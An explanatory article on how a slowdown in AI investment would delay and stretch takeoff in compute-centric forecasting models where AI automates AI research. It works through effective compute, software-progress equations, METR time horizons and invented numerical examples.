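# How a slowdown in AI investment affects takeoff models in which AI automates AI research

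## How takeoff models turn spending into AI progress

Takeoff models are mathematical forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence will improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. In compute-centric models, money buys computing power, computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI speeds up the research. Until AI is good enough at research for that last step to work, progress depends on human researchers and on what investors are willing to pay for. If investors stop providing that money for some years before then, the speedup presumably starts later, and it may also be slower once it starts.

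The main models go back to 2020, when Ajeya Cotra released Bio Anchors with the post *Draft report on AI timelines* to estimate when AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presented the Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The research institute Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how AI automation affects the whole economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which estimates dates for milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a much simpler related model by Thomas Kwa in *A simpler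 AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and development.

### From money to effective compute

Computing power, or compute, is counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). *GATE* bases its price of compute on Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Epoch AI built the model. An H100 cost about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. Large buyers pay more because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between thousands of chips. When worldwide orders surge, the price of each additional unit also rises because the chip supply chain cannot expand quickly.

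A dollar buys more compute over time because chips improve, and how fast they improve also depends on spending. *GATE* includes an equation for hardware research, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out one for that model. In a long slowdown in investment, there would therefore be less money to spend on compute at first, and later each dollar would also buy less compute than it otherwise would have.

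An AI company then divides its compute among training, the long calculation that produces a finished model, experiments, in which researchers try out ideas, and serving customers. Later in a takeoff, some compute also runs the AI systems that do research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) counts training and experiments together as research compute and leaves out the compute that serves customers. A funding slowdown can slow progress in two ways. The next model is smaller or less thoroughly trained if the company has less compute for training. Researchers also find better algorithms more slowly when they have less compute for experiments, so every later training run achieves less with the same chips.

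In these models, software efficiency (S) measures how good the algorithms are by how much capability a unit of compute yields, relative to a base year. Epoch AI uses a concrete version of this measure when it tests individual algorithms on a scaled-down version of the language model GPT-2. An algorithm with a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2 reaches the same accuracy at predicting text with half the compute.

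Estimates of how fast S grows vary widely. In Open Philanthropy's published version of the Full Takeoff Model, S doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year, which Davidson chose as a conservative figure. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, which is growth of 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold, and METR's simplified model starts from 5-fold in January 2026. This spread is a good reason to distrust any exact date from these models. The growth rate of S also affects how much of AI progress comes from better software rather than from buying more compute. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, more than half of the progress towards very capable AI comes from software.

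Multiplying compute by software efficiency gives effective compute:

E = C × S

The models measure capability by effective compute, E, which is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S. A training run with 100 times the compute of a 2020 run, on software ten times as efficient, has 1,000 times the effective compute. Because E is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of C and S. Spending enters the models through C, which is dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar.

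This strong simplification implies that enough raw compute could have made up for any idea missing in 2020, an assumption stated in Open Philanthropy's summary of the Full Takeoff Model. *GATE* acknowledges that its measure of effective compute leaves out the supply and quality of data, and that a single number cannot capture algorithms that help more at one scale than at another. Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. If so, C and S are less separate than the formula implies, and a shortage of compute would also limit the value of ideas that researchers already have.

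### The law of software progress

Software improves through research, and the models describe this with an equation that economists already used for research in general. *GATE* traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. In its simplest form it reads:

growth of S = k × C^λ × S^(−β)

The left-hand side is the annual proportional growth rate of software efficiency. The constant k sets the overall pace and includes the effect of everything other than compute, most importantly researchers' work. Strictly, C is the compute used for experiments, but it can also stand for training compute as long as a company splits its compute in fixed proportions, because the two then rise and fall together.

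The exponent λ (lambda) expresses how strongly research responds to more compute. Doubling the pace of research takes twice the compute if λ = 1 and four times the compute if λ = 0.5. The difficulty exponent β (beta) expresses how quickly further improvements get harder as software improves. If β were zero, past improvements would not make later ones harder. The higher β is, the faster researchers use up the easy ideas. METR's simplified model puts β somewhere between 0.3 and 1, which is a wide range for such an important parameter.

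Suppose AI automates none of the research, and λ and β are both 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic. With C = 1, S = 1 and k = 0.7 a year, software efficiency starts out doubling in about a year. If compute quadruples and S stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency doubles, because 4^0.5 = 2. If S quadruples and compute stays fixed, the growth rate halves. If both quadruple, the effects cancel and the growth rate stays at 0.7 a year. So when compute grows at the same rate as software efficiency, each fourfold gain in software efficiency takes about two years.

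If compute stays frozen at 1, the first fourfold gain in software takes 2.9 years and the second takes 5.7. The second takes longer because the easy improvements have already been made and there are no extra experiments to make up for it. Freezing compute slows effective compute (E) even more than software, because E also includes compute (C) directly. E takes 8.6 years to rise sixteenfold, compared with two years when compute grows.

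The papers differ more in notation than in the underlying law. Whitfill and colleagues write A for software efficiency and, confusingly, E for experiment compute. *GATE* uses φ for the difficulty exponent and measures research input in dollars of research spending. METR's simplified model uses ζ instead of the λ in the equation above and has a separate term for human labour. Translating their results into C, S, λ and β makes them comparable.

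### From effective compute to faster research

The Full Takeoff Model ties the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform to the effective compute used to train it. In the model's best-guess scenario, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them. This gap is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. Research tasks require slightly less training compute than tasks in the economy at large, so AI can already perform more than 20% of AI research tasks when it reaches 20% in the rest of the economy.

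The automation threshold is the level of effective compute at which AI does enough AI research to speed it up markedly. In most models automation increases gradually, and METR's simplified model uses an S-shaped curve that approaches full automation but never reaches it. Forecasters who want a date therefore have to choose a point along the way. The AI Futures Project chooses the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. In the December 2025 version of its model, the project estimated the effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. In 2026 it added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers, and it now gives the most weight to the speed-up.

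If AI takes over half of research tasks and does them so quickly that they never hold anything up, people can concentrate on the other half and the work gets done twice as fast. In general, automating a share f of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1−f), which is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%.

Automating AI research adds labour, but software research also needs compute for experiments. In METR's simplified model, the chosen parameters imply that ten times the labour with the same compute speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 1.2 to 2.2. The AI Futures Project also expects further coding automation to matter less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

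In the law of software progress, automation corresponds to a rising k. As k rises, software efficiency grows faster. This increases effective compute, which increases the share of research that is automated and raises k again. The basic version in Whitfill and colleagues leaves out this loop because it has no term for labour. They acknowledge this and restrict their forecasts to the period in which compute limits research.

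Takeoff is the period in which the loop runs, but its start and end differ between models. In the Full Takeoff Model, it lasts from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project usually measures it from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. METR's simplified model covers only the period before AI does nearly all AI research.

### Slower growth, freezes and cuts

The mildest form of "less money for AI" is slower growth, in which spending still rises every year but by a smaller percentage. Forecasters already include some of this slowing in their default assumptions. In METR's simplified model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and between 2030 and 2058 the yearly growth factor gradually falls from 2 to 1.25. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth slows in the near future, as developers reach limits on chips, energy, recruiting or investment.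 Epoch AI describes how cautious investors could cause such a slowdown even while they remain confident in AI. They would rather fund a scale-up in tenfold steps, checking the returns after each one, than fund a thousandfold scale-up all at once. These steps take longer as lead times grow.

A freeze holds yearly spending at its present level. This is less severe than freezing compute, as in the example above, because a fixed budget buys better chips each year. Bio Anchors estimated from past trends that FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same budget buys four times as much compute after five years.

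If a company cuts spending below its present level, its computing power should fall later than its budget because the chips it already owns keep running, although hardware depreciates quickly in *GATE*. A cut could also leave less money for salaries. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that if growth in compute slowed, growth in research staff would slow too.

Any of these can be temporary or lasting. If compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year and then stays flat for two years, it ends up almost seven times below its old trend. If growth then resumes at 2.6-fold a year, compute reaches every later level two years late. Investors might also shorten the delay with a burst of spending. In a lasting slowdown, the old growth rate never returns, and compute falls further behind the trend every year.

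### Shift and stretch

A delay in compute can shift later milestones, moving them all back by the same amount, or stretch them, which also lengthens the time between them. A timeline with two stages and invented numbers illustrates the difference. The first stage runs from today to the automation threshold, and the second is takeoff, which ends when AI far surpasses people.

| Case | Automation threshold | End of takeoff | Length of takeoff |
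|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | year 4 | year 7 | 3 years |
| Shift only | year 6 | year 9 | 3 years |
| Shift and stretch | year 6 | year 11 | 5 years |

The two delayed cases have the same milestones up to year 6, since both reach the threshold two years late, but their compute and software might differ a good deal. The threshold is a level of E, the product of compute and software, so a company can reach it with plenty of compute and ordinary software, or with less compute and better software. A company that has come through a funding drought is more likely to be short of compute and to have relied on its algorithms. If it is still short of compute when it reaches the threshold, its software improves more slowly from there than it would have without the drought. C^λ is smaller because the company has less compute, and S^(−β) is smaller because its researchers have already used up the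 easier improvements.

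## How slower spending postpones the start of research automation

Until AI does much of the research itself, a company approaches the automation threshold by adding compute and improving its software. A funding slowdown reduces compute directly, but software progress slows only gradually as the company runs fewer experiments. The length of the delay depends on how much software progress eventually slows and how long that takes.

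### Why software slows down along with compute

In the law of software progress, growing experiment compute speeds up software and the using-up of easy ideas slows it down. Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. If software improves very fast, ideas get harder more quickly than new compute can make up for, and progress slows. If software improves very slowly, compute outruns the difficulty and progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where β times the growth of S equals λ times the growth of C:

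long-run growth of S = (λ/β) × growth of C

Growth here is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so halving tenfold annual growth gives about 3.2-fold growth. The constant k has dropped out, so a company with better researchers has better software at any given date, but in the long run its software improves no faster than that of a rival whose compute grows at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues use a λ/β of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which implies that each OOM of compute the company fails to add eventually leaves its software almost one OOM behind where it would otherwise have been.

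In an example with invented numbers, a company is three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute away from the automation threshold. AI does none of the research yet, λ and β are both 1, and compute and software efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOM a year. Effective compute therefore grows by one OOM a year, and the company reaches the threshold in three years.

If compute growth halves permanently, to 0.25 OOM a year, the company needs about 5.4 years. It would need six if software growth halved on the same day, but software keeps most of its pace at first. Software efficiency improves by 0.41 OOM in the first year, 0.32 in the second and 0.28 in the third, and the annual gain eventually falls to 0.25. By the end, software is almost twice as efficient as it would have been with an immediate slowdown. A factor of two is 0.3 OOM, which saves about seven months when effective compute grows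 by half an OOM a year.

The size of this cushion depends on the exponents. If λ and β are both 0.5, the long-run growth rates are the same as before, but new ideas become harder to find at a slower rate, and software progress takes longer to slow down. The company then reaches research automation after 5.0 years.

If compute instead freezes for one year and then returns to its old growth rate, with λ and β again at 1, software still improves by 0.33 OOM during the freeze. The company therefore crosses any threshold less than 0.33 OOM away before the year ends. When compute starts growing again, it is a year behind schedule, but software is further along than it would normally be with that amount of compute. This lead fades because the researchers have already found the ideas that the next experiments would have turned up, and finding harder ones takes more compute. After a few years, the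 company is back on its old path, one year late.

| Distance to the threshold | No slowdown | Half the compute growth, permanently | One-year freeze in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 OOM | 1 year | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 OOMs | 3 years | 5.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 OOMs | 6 years | 11.4 years | 7.0 years |

The delay from the freeze approaches one year as the threshold gets more distant, but never exceeds it. For a company only 0.1 OOM short of the threshold, the delay is about six weeks. The delay from a lasting slowdown grows with distance without limit. So whether investors pause or settle into a slower pace matters a great deal, unless the threshold is already close.

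### From budgets to chips

A freeze in spending is milder than a freeze in compute, partly because chips improve and partly because flat capital spending can keep enlarging the stock of chips for years, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. A company that tripled its own stock last year bought two-thirds of its chips in that year. If it spends the same amount this year on chips that are 30% more cost-effective, its stock still grows almost 1.9-fold. In OOMs, that is a little over half its previous growth, so the first year of this spending freeze is closer to the halved growth in the example than to the frozen compute.

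OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, which makes them more exposed to a spending slowdown. A flat rental budget buys more compute only if rental prices fall, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Prices would presumably drop in a slump as other customers cut back too, and a developer that still had money could rent cheaply.

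A company can also cover a shortage for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI thinks this could let the leading developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even with slower growth in total compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that training uses a tenth of research compute. If a company doubled that share to a fifth, its training compute would rise by 0.30 OOM and its experiment compute would fall by only 0.05. With λ/β at 0.95, the net gain would be about 0.25 OOM even after software had adjusted, or three months of progress at one OOM a year. Each further shift would gain less and take more compute from experiments.

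Past investment adds a further lag. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *AI stocks could crash* in 2024 that a crash could modestly lengthen AI timelines by reducing the capital available, for instance to start-ups without revenue. A reader replied that the effect could be large, because exponential growth in compute depends on exponential growth in investment. Todd agreed that a deep and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but said that earlier spending would still produce much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending today, the effects might appear only a couple of years later, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral of lower investment and weaker AI was less likely. Todd also thought that share prices could crash without much of a fall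 in investment, since the big cloud companies have steady revenues, but he became less convinced of this after companies began funding more of the spending with debt.

Compute growth may slow even if investors stay confident. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes around half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. If the 2025 growth trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once their share stops rising, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require the world to more than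 double its AI capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly concludes that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

### What slower compute does to time horizons

Effective compute is abstract, and nobody knows where on its scale the automation threshold lies. Whitfill and colleagues therefore forecast an AI's time horizon, which METR can measure. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and defined it as the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the AI completes with 50% reliability. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people an hour. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

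The derivation starts from the assumption that time horizon depends on effective compute in some unspecified way. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of S)

Replacing the growth of S with its long-run value gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of C

Between 2019 and 2025, both time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is constant, ε must have been constant over those years. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45. With that estimate and a λ/β of 0.95, ten times the compute eventually lengthens the time horizon 7.7-fold, with larger training runs contributing a factor of 2.8 and better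 software a factor of 2.7.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing language models that share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They used several sizes of model from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the theory holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²).

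The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so some sizes used compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949, but some levelling-off remained. They do not consider the result decisive because it is based on only two model families.

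The experiment also leaves half of the theory untested because it holds algorithms fixed. It measures how time horizon responds to training compute, but not how software research responds when experiment compute becomes scarcer. The historical record doesn't help much either, because compute grew at nearly the same rate throughout, with no slump that could show whether software progress slows. The forecast therefore relies on the law of software progress to predict how software research would respond.

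METR's original paper predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. Companies can make up the loss this way if they can usefully shift money from chips to something else, such as researchers, but not if they have less money overall.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With the slowdown, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps to its trend. The slowdown delays one-month tasks at 80% reliability by seven years, but one-week tasks at 50% reliability by only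 about two.

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. AI reaches milestones due before 2028 almost on schedule. For later ones, each remaining doubling of the time horizon takes longer than it otherwise would, and the delays add up. Requiring higher reliability increases the delay just as requiring longer tasks does, because an AI that completes one-month tasks 50% of the time must improve further to complete them 80% of the time.

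The long delays depend heavily on two assumptions in the forecast. OpenAI's projections ended in 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate, so all growth after 2030 is extrapolated from a single year of planned growth. They also assumed that ε stays constant. When they let it decline as compute grows, as the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Each further gain then requires a larger increase in compute, so every milestone falls later in the slow period.

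The model has no term for labour, so it also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own software progress without more compute. Its forecast is therefore valid only until AI systems start to contribute substantially to research. METR's original paper considered substantial automation of AI research likely once time horizons reached tens of hours. A working week is about 40 hours and a working month more than 160, so on METR's view the feedback begins before the one-month milestone. The two-year delay for one-week tasks is therefore a better guide to the start of research automation than the seven-year delay for one-month tasks in the forecasting paper's abstract, though the version with a declining ε would make the two-year delay much longer.

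Progress since then has been faster than the trend in the paper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period, but about 131 days since 2023. Going from one-day to one-month tasks takes four to five doublings, or 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one. If the faster rate continues, AI reaches more of the milestones before any slowdown in 2028, so a slowdown would delay them less or not at all.

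The recent pace of growth in time horizons may not continue. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to a rapid shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Companies can make that shift only once, and the post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. If this explanation is right, the recent speed-up is a temporary departure from the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and the effect of a compute slowdown would be clearer once the speed-up ends.

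OpenAI has revised its plans in both directions since September 2025. In early 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion in total compute spending by 2030, well below the $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments it had outlined the year before, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*. Over the same months, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported that the company had raised its forecast of the cash it would burn in 2028 from $47 billion to $85 billion. The takeoff forecast depends less on these totals than on the year in which growth slows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* showed no sign of a slump by November 2026, with compute spending growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

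### Researchers as a second channel

A slump also affects people. The reader who replied to Todd expected a crash to break the growth in the number of people joining the field as well as the growth in investment, and both feed into algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to their model in an appendix. In the law of software progress, they replace C^λ with

(C^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

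where L is the number of researchers and α is their weight relative to experiment compute. For OpenAI they use an α of about 0.67, which gives researchers twice the weight of compute, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year.

If compute growth halves and hiring continues as before, time horizon growth falls by about 45%. If hiring slows in proportion, time horizon growth falls by the full 50%, as in the main model. Slower hiring adds only about five percentage points, despite the weight on researchers, because OpenAI's staff was growing much more slowly than its compute, so hiring contributed little to time horizon growth. Training runs also get larger with more compute even if no one new is hired.

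Layoffs could do more damage than a hiring freeze because they immediately reduce the number of researchers. With α at 0.67 and λ at 1, a company that dismissed half of its researchers would slow its software research by about 37%, roughly the same as if it lost three-quarters of its experiment compute. METR's simplified model gives labour much less weight, and its parameters imply a loss of only 5% to 21% from the same layoffs. How much hiring matters in a slump therefore depends on whether researchers or experiments limit software progress, which is still unsettled.

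### How far the dates move when the inputs change

Forecasters have revised their models' inputs both up and down, and the results give some idea of how much the predicted dates depend on those inputs. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with its own forecasting model. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, with the world's stock of compute growing 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. For its new model in December 2025, the project lowered its projections for both compute and staff at the leading company. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this change alone delayed the predicted date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, by about one year.

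That year was part of a larger revision that moved the forecast with median parameters from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years came from smaller estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone, and about one year from other parameters. The remaining year came from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out of software progress. In the old model, a slump in compute would not have slowed software research, so part of the delay described here would not have appeared.

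The AI Futures Project told a reader that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour the further ahead it looks. If AI needs more effective compute than expected, the extra growth has to come in those slower years, so the delay is longer when funding growth is already slowing.

Updated inputs have moved the Full Takeoff Model's forecast earlier. The original inputs had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the model predicted AI that can automate the whole economy by around 2040. By 2024, training compute was growing at least fourfold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold. This faster growth alone moves the model's date more than five years earlier, to late 2034. Evidence that AI could already do a small part of AI research also suggested a lower threshold for automation, and the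 two changes together bring the date to around 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise finds that newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A funding slowdown that lasted long enough to undo the faster growth would presumably push the date back by several years, although not all the way to 2040 if the lower threshold is right.

New evidence about capabilities can move the dates as much as slower spending does. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), two forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought their median dates for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. The project's next update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), still used the compute and labour projections from December 2025, although one of the forecasters had since come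 to expect more capital spending on AI. In the December 2025 version of the model, according to METR, changing a single parameter, how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049, a much larger shift than the one year from slower compute and hiring.

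## Whether a late start also lengthens what follows

The example company reaches the automation threshold after three years if its compute keeps growing as before, and after 5.4 years if compute growth halves. Effective compute is a thousand times today's on both dates, but more of the increase comes from software with the slowdown. Compute and software efficiency each grow 32-fold without the slowdown, while compute grows 23-fold and software efficiency 44-fold with it.

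The slowed company reaches the takeoff threshold late and with 29% less compute, which slows its software progress by 29% if λ is 1. Its software is also 40% better, which slows progress by a further 29% if β is 1. Its software efficiency therefore grows by 0.26 OOM a year at the threshold, about half the rate of 0.50 OOM a year without the slowdown.

### How long takeoff lasts from each starting point

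Once AI systems do the research, better software also means more research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency and puts the product in the place of human researchers in Jones's equation. The result is

growth of S = constant × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Compute now stands for the chips that run AI researchers, where before the threshold it stood for the chips that run experiments, but it still enters to the power λ. If compute stays fixed after the company crosses the threshold, the equation becomes

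growth of S = g × (S/S₀)^φ

Here S₀ is software efficiency at the crossing and g is its growth rate at that point. The exponent φ, which equals λ − β in Ord's version, combines the effects of the growing AI workforce and the growing difficulty of the research. Software progress speeds up if φ is positive and slows down if φ is negative. The sign of φ is uncertain, so the calculation below covers both cases.

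Ord calculates the time to reach any level by adding up the time that each small gain takes. A 100-fold gain in software efficiency takes 1.8/g years if φ is 0.5, 4.6/g years if φ is zero and software grows at a steady rate, and 18/g years if φ is −0.5. Here g is a continuous growth rate, so 0.50 OOM a year counts as 1.15 and 0.26 OOM as 0.59. The table continues the invented example and does not come from any published model.

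| | No slowdown | Half the compute growth, permanently | One-year freeze in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reaches the threshold | year 3.0 | year 5.4 | year 4.0 |
| Growth of software at the threshold | 0.50 OOM a year | 0.26 OOM a year | 0.48 OOM a year |
| 100-fold software gain, φ = 0.5 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 100-fold software gain, φ = 0 | 4.0 years | 7.8 years | 4.1 years |
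| 100-fold software gain, φ = −0.5 | 16 years | 31 years | 16 years |

A lasting slowdown makes takeoff start later and also take almost twice as long. This is true whatever the value of φ, but the number of extra years varies widely. If φ is 0.5, the company completes the 100-fold gain 3.9 years late, and 2.4 of those years come from the late start. If φ is −0.5, it finishes about 17 years late, and nearly all of the delay comes after the threshold. The longer takeoff therefore adds little time if software progress feeds on itself strongly, but accounts for most of the delay if it doesn't.

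The one-year freeze mostly shifts the timeline, because the company is almost back on its old path when it reaches the threshold. A freeze that starts closer to the threshold causes less delay before it but a slower start after it. For example, a company only 0.3 OOM away crosses during the freeze, about seven months late, with its software growing half as fast as it would have otherwise.

### What the calculation leaves out

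Compute would presumably keep growing after the threshold. Suppose it grows at 0.50 OOM a year without the slowdown and 0.25 OOM a year with it, and λ is still 1. When φ is 0.5, the 100-fold gain then takes 0.9 years without the slowdown and 1.8 years with it. When φ is −0.5, it takes 2.6 and 5.1 years. The slowdown still roughly doubles the time, but the gain no longer takes 16 or 31 years. Those figures came from holding compute fixed for decades, which is a harsher assumption than a funding slowdown.

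The result also depends on the exponents. With λ and β both at 0.5, the slowed company's software is growing at 57% of its normal rate at the threshold. If φ is 0.5, a 100-fold gain at fixed compute then takes 2.8 years instead of 1.6. This increase in time is slightly smaller than with the earlier exponents, but extra compute offsets less of it.

In the main example, the company can restore the normal growth rate by doubling its compute at the crossing. Its compute would then be well above what it would have had without the slowdown. It needs the extra compute because it has already found the easy improvements. With λ and β at 0.5, it would have to roughly triple its compute.

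One possible source of extra research compute is the compute that serves customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an illustrative lab that devotes 50% of its compute to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Moving all the customers' compute to capability research would increase the compute for that research 1.9-fold. But one leading lab's accounts for 2026, which Gan also cites, show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that went to research, moving the rest would increase research compute by at most 37%. A company short of money would also lose the revenue from those customers, so this doesn't look like a way out of a slump.

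The calculation makes two other simplifications. It assumes the growth rate doesn't jump at the threshold, although AI would presumably make research faster at once. If that boost is the same with and without the slowdown, both takeoffs shorten in proportion and the ratio stays the same. The formula also ignores how long each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can only head towards infinity within a finite time if it shrinks towards zero. With φ at 0.5, software efficiency doubles every three weeks by the end of the 100-fold gain, or every six weeks after the slowdown. If building and testing an improved AI takes at least a month however much compute is available, the faster takeoff reaches that limit first, and the slowdown stretches the last part of takeoff less than the table implies.

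### Losing the help of intermediate systems

The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with research before the threshold and fully automates it afterward. In most published models, automation increases gradually, so a funding slowdown also delays the early, partial automation that would have sped up progress toward the threshold. This delays the threshold further.

Suppose that AI multiplies the pace of software research by a factor that rises smoothly from one today to about three at the threshold. With λ and β at 1 again, the example company reaches the threshold after 2.6 years with normal compute growth and after 4.7 years with half the compute growth. If AI had sped up research on the original schedule despite the slowdown, the slowed company would have needed about 4.3 years. So about five months of the two-year delay come from having weaker AI assistants before the threshold.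 When the company reaches the threshold, its software again grows about half as fast as it would have without the slowdown, at 0.35 OOM a year instead of 0.69.

The delay is a little shorter than the 2.4 years in the version with a switch, because partial automation speeds up both paths. With the ramp, however, a forecaster who adjusts a forecast that includes AI assistance needs to account for both the missing compute and its effect on the AI assistants that compute would have helped create.

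The Full Takeoff Model of 2023 has a much longer ramp, with a best guess of four OOMs between 20% and full automation. Open Philanthropy first estimated how long this would take if people only demonstrated the AI systems and never put them to work. A simple calculation gave eight years, at an average of half an OOM a year, and the full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gave about 12. With AI systems doing a growing share of the research and of the wider economy's work, the estimate fell to about five years.

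A simple mathematical model explains most of this difference. Let x be the distance still to go, starting at 1 and ending at 0. Progress has a constant speed of 1 without automation and a speed of 1/x with it, so automation makes progress ten times as fast when a tenth of the distance remains. The whole distance takes 1 unit of time without automation and 0.5 with it. Because AI has already automated some tasks when takeoff begins, Open Philanthropy counts only the last 80% of the distance, which takes 0.8 units without automation and 0.32 with it. This 2.5-fold difference is almost the same as in the full simulation.

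In this small model, the first half of the distance takes three-quarters of the time because AI's help is still weak. The full simulations follow a similar pattern. Ten years before AI can perform all cognitive tasks, software efficiency takes a median of 2.9 years to double. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two years to go and 0.2 years with one year to go. An early funding slowdown therefore has much more time to hold back progress than one in the last year, which would barely have begun before takeoff was over.

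In the Full Takeoff Model, automation multiplies the effect of human investment. If rising investment doubles the resources for hardware research and AI doubles their effect, research input rises fourfold. If investment stays flat, research input only doubles. This is how a slowdown in investment lengthens takeoff in this model, even if AI is equally capable at each stage.

Some of the effect would appear gradually, because software and hardware progress depend on cumulative research spending. Open Philanthropy's fit implies that each doubling of cumulative software spending yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If spending has been growing at 25% a year, cumulative spending also grows at 25%, and software efficiency grows at 31%. If annual spending then stays flat, cumulative spending grows by a smaller percentage each year. After four years, its growth rate has fallen to 12.5%,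 and software efficiency growth has halved to about 16%.

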